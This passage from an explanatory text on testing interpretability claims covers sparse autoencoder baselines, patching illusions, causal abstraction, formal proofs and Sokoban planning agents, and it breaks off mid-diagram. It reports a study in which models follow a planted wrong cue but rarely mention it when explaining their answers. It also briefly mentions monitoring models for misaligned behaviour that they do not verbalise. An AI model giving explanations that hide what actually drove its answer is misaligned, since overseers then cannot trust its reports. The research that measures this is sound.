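Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different words. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, but in random models most features stayed tied to one word or a few. A feature that is active on a single word is easy to describe, so it can get a high score without reflecting anything the network has learned. The researchers conclude that a high average score is not evidence that autoencoders find more in trained models, though they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more there. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders extracted considerably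 more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random ones. Results from language models may therefore not carry over to game-playing controllers, which is a reason to run the baseline each time.

Circuits can also be too easy to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports exhaustive searches in which one tiny network trained to compute XOR (1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1) had 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations per network from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though not beyond four tasks. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, exhaustive searches of this kind find incompatible explanations even in random networks. If so, finding a circuit that fits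 is weak evidence that training produced that particular algorithm.

### Features that depend on the autoencoder's size

Even in a trained network, a feature is partly a product of the researcher's settings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders could recover a unique and complete list of a network's basic features. By combining features from autoencoders of different sizes, they showed that the lists were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the first one's decoder, which holds the direction for each feature. Features from large autoencoders often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so they were not basic units.

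One autoencoder might have a feature for red doors where a smaller one has separate features for red things and for doors. Both could be useful, but the claim "this agent has a red-door feature" is then partly about the autoencoder. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size that suits the task or looking for another way to find basic units. To make a claim about the agent, researchers can also repeat the experiment with several sizes and keep only the conclusions that hold across them, such as "changing the activations that track red doors changes this agent's route."

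### How patching can wake up an unused direction

Interventions are a rung above probes on the causal ladder, but they can also succeed for the wrong reason. Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If $h$ is the activation vector in the run they are changing, $h'$ is the vector in the run they are copying from, and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

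$$h_{patched}=h+(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h)\,v.$$

This changes the output as intended only if the two runs differ along $v$ and moving along $v$ can affect the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that these two properties of $v$ can come from two unrelated directions.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three activations, $h=(x,0,x)$, and outputs $0h_1+2h_2+1h_3$, which equals $x$. The first activation varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second could change the output, but it is always 0. Only the third carries the signal. Now take $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which mixes the first two, and copy from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$:

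1. The activations are $(5,0,5)$ in the first run and $(1,0,1)$ in the second.
2. Along $v$, the runs differ by $4/\sqrt2$, entirely because of the first activation.
3. The patch adds $(4/\sqrt2)\,v=(2,2,0)$ to the second run, which gives $(3,2,1)$.
4. The output is now $0\times3+2\times2+1\times1=5$.

The patch makes the network behave exactly as if its input had been 5, but the activation that carries the input is still 1. The patch worked by switching on the second activation, which the network never uses in normal operation. From the behavior alone, a researcher might wrongly conclude that $v$ is where the network stores the input.

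Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. In the task they studied, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the model should predict "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model keeps track of which name came first and found that one block of neurons in layer 8 contributed very little. But the team found a direction in that block that, when patched, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, measured in log-odds.

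Several controls suggest that this result was misleading. The block has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the rest of the model. When the team removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole block slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. When the team replaced the block's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction that worked, and its effect was larger than the original.

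A direction in the residual stream passed the comparable tests. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 140.7%, so on average the model came to favour the wrong name. With the part that the relevant attention heads could not read removed, patching still reduced the preference by 127.5%.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues developed the method that Makelov's team used to find the direction. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they reject the word "illusion" and make three main objections.

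The removal test can reject a correct answer. In the copying network, everyone agrees that the third activation carries the signal, and patching its value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5. But part of that activation's direction lies in the null space of the output weights. Removing that part reduces the output to 1.8, so the correct direction looks illusory by this test.

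Wu and colleagues also dispute that there was much of an effect to explain. Patching the direction in GPT-2 changed only 4.2% of the model's predictions, while they got about 70% in the residual stream. They interpret 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and point out that log-odds can fall by half without any prediction changing. Makelov's team had chosen log-odds because several components often contribute to the same task, so one of them can matter without changing a prediction by itself.

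The last objection is to a second experiment, in which Makelov's team changed facts that a larger model recalled, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The team fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues expect such a direction not to work on other facts.

The first objection shows that the removal test alone is not enough to call a direction illusory, but it does not address the random weights. If a search can find a working direction in a block that has learned nothing, finding one in the trained block is poor evidence that the block learned to carry the information. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* treats the dispute as one about aims, since a direction that reliably controls the output may be useful even if it misdescribes the normal mechanism. That is fair if the aim is to steer a controller, but a claim about why the controller normally acts as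 it does needs stronger evidence. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for that evidence in places that all the relevant information must pass through, such as the residual stream, and checking more than the final output.

### A planted cause

A method is easier to judge when researchers already know what caused the behaviour. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, planted a cause to study how language models explain their own answers. Before each multiple-choice question, the models saw a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. They answered the question and then explained their answer. The study tested whether the explanation drew on the cue that had caused the answer, or whether the model made up a plausible reason from the answer alone.

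Over 2,116 questions, the cue raised the rate of choosing the wrong option it named by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B, compared with the same questions without the cue. The explanations attributed the answer to the cue in only 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of cases. These low rates do not settle whether the models used the cue when writing their explanations, because a model could use it without mentioning it.

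Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for three kinds of internal evidence, each with its own control. The first was evidence that a few components accounted for most of the cue's effect on the explanation, and its control was a random set of components of the same kinds from the same layers. On separate questions, the top components recovered 1.85 times as much of the effect as the random ones, short of the required factor of 2, and the effect was also too small relative to its spread. The same procedure had worked in an earlier trial on a different cue's effect on the answer, where 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the effect. The procedure can therefore find a large effect but may miss a small one.

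The second kind of evidence came from copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run. This moved the measured output by 0.194, but copying from a run whose cue named a different wrong option moved it by 0.189. In a comparison that also corrected for prompt length, the difference between the two was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Almost any activations copied from another run would have had an effect, whichever cue that run used, so the 0.194 shift alone does not show that the explanation uses what the answer used.

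For the third, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that recovered which option the cue had named. On held-out questions, these directions explained 94% to 97% of the variance in the three models. Eftekharizadeh then erased the relevant direction, or set it to the value it would have had under a different cue, and measured the effect as a fraction of the effect of changing the cue itself.

This step used two controls. One was a random direction drawn to match the typical spread of the activations. The other was a direction fitted by the same procedure after scrambling the labels for which option each cue named. Scrambling removes the consistent link to the cue but keeps whatever else the fitting procedure picks up.

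The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the cue direction produced 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. This was more than erasing the random direction produced in all three repetitions. But the scrambled-label direction, with edits of about the same size, reproduced 61 to 76% of the erasure effect. The result therefore failed the rule fixed in advance, which required the upper end of the confidence interval for this share to be below 50%. The random control alone would have made the result look like a small but real mechanism. Scrambling also changes which pairs of options the procedure compares, so this control is strict but doesn't isolate the cue perfectly. Qwen3-1.7B had no clear effect to test, and the clearest effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01%.

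The warehouse engineers could run the same control in their empty aisles by adding a direction fitted to shuffled "person" and "no person" labels. If this made the robot stop or detour in 60% of runs, compared with 70% for the probe's direction, most of the effect would be unrelated to people.

### The result that passed

Eftekharizadeh later tested a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, under the same rules. The cue moved its answers by 29.7 points, less than half as much as in the 3B model, but was almost as easy to recover from its activations. Replacing the cue direction had 0.047% of the effect of changing the cue itself. This effect was tiny but clearly above zero, exceeded both controls in all three repetitions, and met every condition set in advance.

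The result is still hard to interpret. The cue edits were roughly three times as large as the scrambled-label edits and twelve times as large as the random ones, so they may have had more effect because they changed more. The answer also stayed fixed while the cue changed, so a cue that had agreed with the answer now contradicted it. The model could have been responding to that disagreement rather than to which option the cue named. Eftekharizadeh reported the pass along with both problems, and did not rescale the edits or change the rule afterwards.

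### Rules for running the test

Researchers should choose where to intervene before they see what the intervention does. If they try 20 layers and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Eftekharizadeh used a separate set of questions to choose layers by how well the cue could be read from them. This prevents a search for the best-looking effect, but it can lead to a poor choice of layer. The cue was part of the prompt, so it was easiest to read in early layers, which need not be where the explanation uses it.

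Researchers should also match the sizes of the edits, or at least report them. Two directions of the same length can still produce edits of different sizes, because erasing a direction removes however much of the activation lies along it. If the activations average 3 along one direction and 1 along another, the first edit is three times as large. A control edit that is too large can hide a real effect, and one that is too small can make a false effect look specific.

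The final test needs data that were not used in the design. Erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the questions used to settle the design for the fourth model, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.0006, with an interval that included zero. The new data should also differ in ways that matter for the claim. Makelov and colleagues tested their GPT-2 directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. The equivalent for a robot or a game-playing agent would be new buildings or levels, since extra frames from the same runs would nearly duplicate the old ones.

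When a test fails, we should usually conclude that the claim is not established, rather than that it is false. How far a failure should lower belief depends on how likely the test was to succeed if the claim were true. In the opening example, with the control, a failure would lower belief from 50% to 18%. But suppose a less sensitive test succeeds with probability 0.2 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. Starting from 50% again, a success would raise belief to 80%, while a failure would lower it only to 46%.

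Eftekharizadeh's direction tests are probably closer to the second case. They changed one direction at one position in one layer, so the explanation could still use the cue by some other route. The results don't establish either that the explanations use the cue or that the models ignore it when they explain themselves.

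## How is a complete account of a controller tested?

Probing, ablating or patching a direction tests one piece of a network, but researchers sometimes claim that a whole controller follows a particular procedure, such as "it divides distance by speed and brakes if the result is under 2 seconds." The main framework for testing such a claim is causal abstraction. The researcher writes the procedure as a small causal model, matches each variable to a part of the network, and checks whether changing the variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

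Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an exact definition. Call the network $\mathcal L$ and the small model $\mathcal H$, and let $\tau$ be the map that translates the network's inputs, activations and outputs into values of $\mathcal H$'s variables. Then $\mathcal H$ is a constructive abstraction of $\mathcal L$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets some activations $I$ to values $i$,

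$$\tau(\mathcal L_{I\leftarrow i}(x))=\mathcal H_{\tau(I\leftarrow i)}(\tau(x)).$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the small model.

Nobody can try every intervention on a real network, so researchers test a sample of interchange interventions, which are a form of activation patching. They take the activations that are supposed to hold one variable from a run on one input (the source) and patch them into a run on another (the base). Then they make the same swap in the small model and compare the two outputs.

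### An invented example: the braking controller

Suppose a network receives the distance $D$ to an obstacle and the vehicle's speed $S$, and either brakes or does not. Its engineers think it computes the time to collision, $T=D/S$, in a set of activations $Z$, and brakes if $T<2$ seconds.

In the base run, the obstacle is 30 m away and the speed is 10 m/s, so $T$ is 3 seconds and the controller does not brake. In the source run, the obstacle is 10 m away and the speed is the same, so $T$ is 1 second and the controller brakes. The engineers copy $Z$ from the source run into the base run. If they are right, the controller will now brake for an obstacle 30 m away, because its later layers receive a time of 1 second. If it does not brake, either the procedure is wrong or $Z$ is not where the controller stores $T$.

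Braking would only weakly support the claim that $Z$ holds the time, because the two runs have the same speed. If $Z$ held only the distance, the later layers would combine the copied 10 m with the base run's 10 m/s, and the controller would still brake. A better pair has a base run of 30 m at 5 m/s (6 seconds) and a source run of 20 m at 20 m/s (1 second). If $Z$ holds the time, the controller should brake after the swap. If $Z$ holds the distance, the later layers will combine 20 m with 5 m/s, which gives 4 seconds, and the controller should not brake.

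Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the small model give the same output. For $n$ pairs of a base $b_j$ and a source $s_j$,

$$\text{IIA}=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\Big[\mathcal L_{Z\leftarrow Z(s_j)}(b_j)=\mathcal H_{T\leftarrow T(s_j)}(b_j)\Big],$$

where $Z(s_j)$ and $T(s_j)$ are the values from the source run, and $\mathbf 1$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the controller does what the small model predicts in 184 of 200 pairs, the score is 92%.

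The meaning of the 92% score depends on how the engineers chose the pairs. If they drew them at random, perhaps 150 of the 200 would have both times on the same side of 2 seconds, so the swap should not change the action in those pairs. Swapping activations that have no effect on braking would match the small model on all 150 and score 75%. The engineers should therefore score only pairs where the swap should change the action, because an irrelevant part of the network scores 0% on these. Half the pairs should go from not braking to braking and half the other way, since otherwise an edit that always triggers the brakes could score well. The engineers can use the remaining pairs to check separately that the swap leaves the action unchanged when it should.

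*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network that correctly computes the logical AND of two inputs in all four cases. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, so there are 32 possible swaps. The network disagreed with the small model on six of them, for an IIA of 81.25%. But only eight of the 32 swaps should change the answer, so the network would have scored 75% even if no swap had any effect.

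The engineers should also look at where the mismatches are. If 14 of the 16 come from speeds above 25 m/s, the procedure may describe the controller only at lower speeds, and they should limit the claim to those speeds. A different rule may fit the higher speeds, and *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) develops the idea of using several causal models together.

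### Finding the right place to swap

A low score can also mean that the engineers divided up the network badly. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with another AND network. Its two hidden activations, $h_1$ and $h_2$, are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if $h_1+h_2>1.8$. On the input $(0,1)$, $h_1$ is −0.34 and $h_2$ is 0.94. To test whether $h_1$ holds the first input, the researchers replace it with 0.60, its value on the input $(1,1)$. The matching swap changes the small model's output to "true", but the network's sum is only 1.54, so it still outputs "false". If they rotate the activations back by 20 degrees before each swap, each of the resulting values holds one input, and the network's output matches the small model's after every swap.

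Their method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to search for a rotation that makes the network's outputs after a swap match the small model's as closely as possible. They trained a network to judge whether two pairs of items were both matching or both mismatched, $(w=x)=(y=z)$, and found a rotation with an IIA of 100% for a small model that first computes $w=x$ and $y=z$.

They also got 100% on a language task, where the small model had a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But when they examined the matching part of the network, they found separate representations of the two words rather than a representation of entailment. The swap had worked because it replaced both words at once.

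The braking controller could pass its test in the same way. If $Z$ stores distance and speed separately, a swap replaces both, the later layers divide distance by speed, and the controller brakes exactly when the small model does. A perfect score would then support the claim that $Z$ carries what the controller needs to work out the time to collision, but not that the controller has already worked it out by this point. To check whether it has, the engineers can try to find a part of $Z$ they can swap to change the distance without changing the speed.

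Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes changes that should not affect a network's performance if the proposed procedure is complete. The researcher replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the procedure treats the inputs as equivalent, and measures how much of the performance remains. For a run at 30 m and 10 m/s, the engineers could take $Z$ from a run at 60 m and 20 m/s, since distance divided by speed is 3 seconds in both. They would also use activations from random runs to replace those the procedure treats as irrelevant. If the controller then starts braking at the wrong times, the procedure leaves something out. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat scrubbing as one case of their general theory, along with patching, ablation, sparse autoencoders and steering.

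### Can a flexible map fit anything?

A rotation is a simple kind of map. The definition of causal abstraction also allows complicated ones, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this makes the test empty. If the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations, then any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under five assumptions:

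1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text or digital images.
2. Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
3. For each possible output, every layer has some setting that produces it.
4. The order of the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the network's layers.
5. The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real networks. Roughly, the result holds because a flexible map can compute any variable the algorithm uses from a layer that keeps all the information about the input. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map therefore performs the algorithm's computation, which the network itself may not perform.

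A controller that computes $D/S$ and brakes when the result is below 2 behaves the same as one that computes $2S$ and brakes when $D$ is less than that. Interchange interventions are supposed to distinguish the two, but with an unrestricted map, both procedures could score 100% on the same network.

The problem also appears in practice. Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality task with two kinds of map, a rotation-like linear map and a more flexible one consisting of a small neural network. With the linear map, the score dropped sharply in the third layer, which might suggest that the network being studied no longer held the two equalities there in a usable form. With the flexible map, the score was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even on a network with random weights. The team then tested Pythia language models on naming the recipient, as in the sentence about Mary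 and John. The flexible map reached 100% on untrained models of every size. It also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task.

One reply is to restrict the map and test it on inputs of a different kind from those used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, with no guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs. New pairs of the same kind are not a sufficient test, because random networks passed on held-out pairs in their experiments. The engineers could fit their map at speeds of 5 to 15 m/s and test it at 20 to 30 m/s, with an untrained copy of the controller as a baseline.

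Restricting the map brings back an assumption about how networks store information. Most researchers allow only linear maps, but there is good evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly, so a low score could mean that the procedure is wrong or only that the map is too simple. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to settle this trade-off, but researchers can report how the score changes with the map's complexity. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the most complex map scored nearly 100% throughout training. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task. The linear result is therefore much better evidence that the model learned something like the algorithm.

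### Neurons, directions or features?

Whoever writes a complete account has to choose its units, which could be individual neurons, directions that combine many neurons, or features from a sparse autoencoder. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, built partly to compare these choices. The benchmark has four tasks (naming the recipient in a sentence, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question) and supplies a fixed altered version of each input, so that every method is tested on the same swaps. The main models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B.

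One track of the benchmark tests how well a method locates a given causal variable. Distributed alignment search did best, and autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons. The comparison favours distributed alignment search to some extent, because it learns from the small model's answers while an autoencoder learns from activations alone. But learning from those answers is a good reason to use distributed alignment search when a researcher already has a procedure to test. The private test set for the recipient task uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data, and a flexible map might fail on such new inputs.

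The other track scores methods for finding circuits. If $m$ measures how far the output favours one of two competing answers, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full network's preference, and 0 means that it recovers none of it. Mueller and colleagues compute this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, so that a method cannot look good just because someone picked a convenient size. They also warn that the altered inputs partly define the task. If the alteration replaces a name with a random one, the circuit is for telling the right name from a random name, which is a narrower job than producing the right name.

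The benchmark's result for neurons was surprising at the time, because many researchers had given up on them. Single neurons often respond to apparently unrelated things, and the usual explanation was that networks pack more concepts into a layer than it has neurons. Several teams challenged this view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that language-model computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Cammarata calls the figures preliminary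 and says that they depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, look at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1 8B is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist, which connects two topics that otherwise seem unrelated. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so an account of even one fact may need to list many neurons.

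A complete account is difficult mainly because it must list so many parts. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied in one model raised its loss (a measure of prediction error) by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the increase in loss to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, while the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a clear label, the whole computation might still be too large for anyone to follow.

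Neurons may also suit some networks better than others. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, combinations of neurons gave more complete and easier-to-understand explanations than single neurons did. By contrast, a controller that plays Sokoban has individual channels that mark its upcoming path. For the braking controller, the engineers can test single neurons and then learned directions by swapping them on the same 200 pairs, and keep the simplest units that pass.

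Some researchers no longer put a complete account first. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on decomposing networks into understandable parts, aiming eventually to understand them fully. Over the past year it has shifted towards work with nearer-term uses, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they do not put into words.

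### What a formal proof adds

Swap tests cover only a sample of inputs, so even 200 successes out of 200 don't guarantee success on the next input. A proof can cover every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. The researchers found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to most.

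They wrote 102 proof strategies that used different amounts of this understanding. Each strategy calculates a number from a network's weights, and a theorem guarantees that the true accuracy is at least that high. The table gives averages for three of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every possible input | about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
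| Split the network into its three paths and check each exhaustively | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use the explanation of how each path works | about 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees because the explanation was not exact. Gross and colleagues compare a proof to an ablation that sets everything unexplained to its worst possible values. Each component of a real network contains small irregularities that look like noise, and unless someone can show how these combine, the proof has to cover the case where they all push the output towards the wrong answer. This worst-case error grows across components even if the real error stays small, and some of the short proofs guaranteed almost nothing. This is the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks.

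An advantage of the method over interchange interventions is that a mistaken explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. The theorem holds for any weights, so a bad explanation only lowers the guaranteed accuracy. A proof is evidence for an explanation if it is short and guarantees high accuracy. High guaranteed accuracy alone is not enough, because the exhaustive check gives the best guarantee and requires no understanding.

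In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove the narrower claim that a circuit's outputs stay within a fixed tolerance of the full network's for every input in a small region around chosen examples. Another version of their guarantee covers every value the activations outside the circuit could take as the input varies over such a region. They worked with small image networks and used a neural network verifier, a program that tries to prove a property for a whole range of inputs. One of the networks used TaxiNet, a set of runway images for guiding taxiing aircraft.

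On TaxiNet, an ordinary search that tested sampled inputs took about 0.01 seconds and found circuits with an average of 5.8 components, but only 9.5% of them stayed within the tolerance throughout the region. The provable method took three minutes and found circuits with an average of 6.8 components, all of which stayed within the tolerance. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 46.5% of the circuits from the ordinary search stayed within the tolerance. That search took a quarter of a second per circuit, while the provable method took about 50 minutes. Circuits that reproduce a network's behaviour on test images can therefore fail on almost identical images, and a slightly larger circuit is often enough to prevent this failure.

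Hadad and colleagues also clarify what it means for a circuit to have no unnecessary parts. Suppose a circuit combines three components, $x_2$, $x_1$ and a second copy of $x_1$, with XOR. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so the output is $x_2$. Removing any one component changes the output, which makes all three look necessary, but removing both copies of $x_1$ together changes nothing. Ablating components one at a time would not show that the pair is unnecessary. The researchers prove that under certain conditions their search returns a circuit from which no group of components can be removed.

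Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, and their guarantees cover only small changes to particular images. A proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove. If the braking controller receives distance and speed as two numbers, its engineers can use a verifier to check whether it brakes whenever $D/S<2$ over a range of distances and speeds. If it receives camera images instead, they must first define mathematically which images show an obstacle less than 2 seconds away.

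## What would show that a controller plans?

"This controller plans" is even harder to state precisely than "this controller brakes in time". In classical AI, planning means searching for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and a program that plans in this sense uses a model of its environment to predict where its actions would lead. Nobody gives most learned controllers such a model, and good play alone does not reveal whether a controller has developed one. The claim becomes testable if we split it into four narrower ones:

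1. The controller's activations represent moves that it will make later.
2. It builds this representation by working through what the moves would lead to.
3. The representation drives its actions.
4. The representation changes when the plan would fail.

A controller could meet some of these conditions but not others. If it had memorised solutions, its activations might represent and drive its future moves even though it never worked out their consequences. Its moves could also be predictable from activations that have no effect on them.

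Researchers have reported look-ahead in a chess network and planned rhymes in a language model, but the most detailed account of how a network builds a plan comes from studies of the puzzle game Sokoban. In these studies, an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 area. It can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

### Better play with more time

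*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the type of network that the later studies examine. The network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has a memory of 32 grids, called channels, whose cells match the squares of the board. The training is model-free, meaning that the network receives observations of the board and rewards, but neither a model of the game nor a planning procedure.

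Guez and colleagues chose to define planning by its effects. They questioned whether a definition should exclude a network because of how it works inside if it had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They looked instead for three behavioural signs of planning: coping with new situations, learning from fairly little data, and performing better with more time to compute.

The network did well on all three. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unseen levels, compared with 96% for the next-best architecture. When the team trained it on only 10,000 levels, its solve rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. The gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points. The team also gave the network more time by forcing it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which improved its results on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%.

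Guez and colleagues concluded that the network has "many of the characteristics" of a planner. The evidence supports that careful wording, but it does not establish any of the four narrower claims. Extra time might help simply because detailed information about a distant wall takes several passes to arrive, since the network's kernels (small grids of weights applied at every square) cover only 3 by 3 squares. An agent could benefit from waiting for that information without representing any future moves.

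Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that their own version of the network takes extra time without being forced to. In some levels, the agent walks in a circle back to where it started without touching a box, which looks wasteful because every step reduces its reward. The team recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of a level.

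Several experiments suggest that pacing gives the agent time to compute. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early pacing cycles disappeared. When they replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more often the agents stood still, while the total number of steps spent pacing or standing still stayed roughly constant.

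It is less clear what the network does with the time. Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to predict the network's future moves from its activations. The predictions' accuracy rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 at the same stage of other episodes. But the predictions were also less accurate when a cycle began (51% against 68%), so they had more room to improve.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues tested whether harder look-ahead takes longer. They built levels with one box and target at the entrance to a corridor and another pair at the far end. Pushing the nearby box straight onto the nearby target permanently blocks the corridor. With a corridor of two squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. With 14 squares, it needed three extra steps to solve at least half. We would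 expect this if the agent worked backwards from the far end, but also if information about the far end took longer to arrive. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the activations represent during those extra steps.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush and colleagues' probes for box pushes read a 3 by 3 patch of activations and, in the best layer, scored 0.93 to 0.94 for the four directions, where 1 is perfect. Probes that read the same patch of the board scored 0.40 to 0.42. This comparison favours the activations because they may carry information from elsewhere on the board. But the activation probes also did worse on versions of the network saved early in training, so the architecture alone does not explain the result.

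The team also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list, with one entry for the next action, one for the action after that, and so on. Even with access to a whole layer's activations, probes for the actions one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The plan therefore seems to be more like a map with arrows on it than a list of instructions.

To find out whether the map drives behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They used the probes' directions to mark the squares of the short route as never used and the first square of the long route with the appropriate arrow. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long way round in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way round in 80.6%. Edits using random directions of similar length succeeded in 27.8% and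 4.1% of cases, respectively. In the first layer, the result for boxes was weaker, at 56.2% against 31.5% for random directions.

These were simple, handmade levels. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) ran a comparable test on standard levels from the hardest set, with a more precise way of editing the activations. Changing the arrow for a box made the agent push it in the requested direction only 49.3% of the time. They noticed that the edits tended to fail when the requested push would have trapped the box, so they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious trap. This raised the figure to 82.5%. The change is reasonable if traps explain the failures, but it also gives each test three chances to succeed instead of one. For the agent's own movements, the two figures were 7.1% and 20.7%.

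To test what happens when a plan fails, Bush and colleagues added a wall partway through a level to block the planned route. In all five published examples, the arrows changed to a route that avoided the wall. When they instead removed a wall to open up a shorter route, the arrows changed in three of five examples. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some plans as complete and stop searching for better ones. Five chosen examples of each kind cannot establish a rate, but they support the claim that this agent can replace a blocked plan and does not always switch to a better one.

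The probes also showed arrows growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets as the network ran. This looks a lot like working through consequences, but we cannot tell from the arrows alone what makes the plan grow.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of the network from the 2024 study. They found that many of its channels, which they call path channels, are maps of future moves that can be read without a probe. In a "box-down" channel, for example, high activation at a square means that the agent will push a box down from there.

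The invented level below shows how the parts fit together. The agent is @, the box is b, the target is x, and walls are #. Walls also surround the level.

```
     The level            The finished plan

     A B C D                  A B C D
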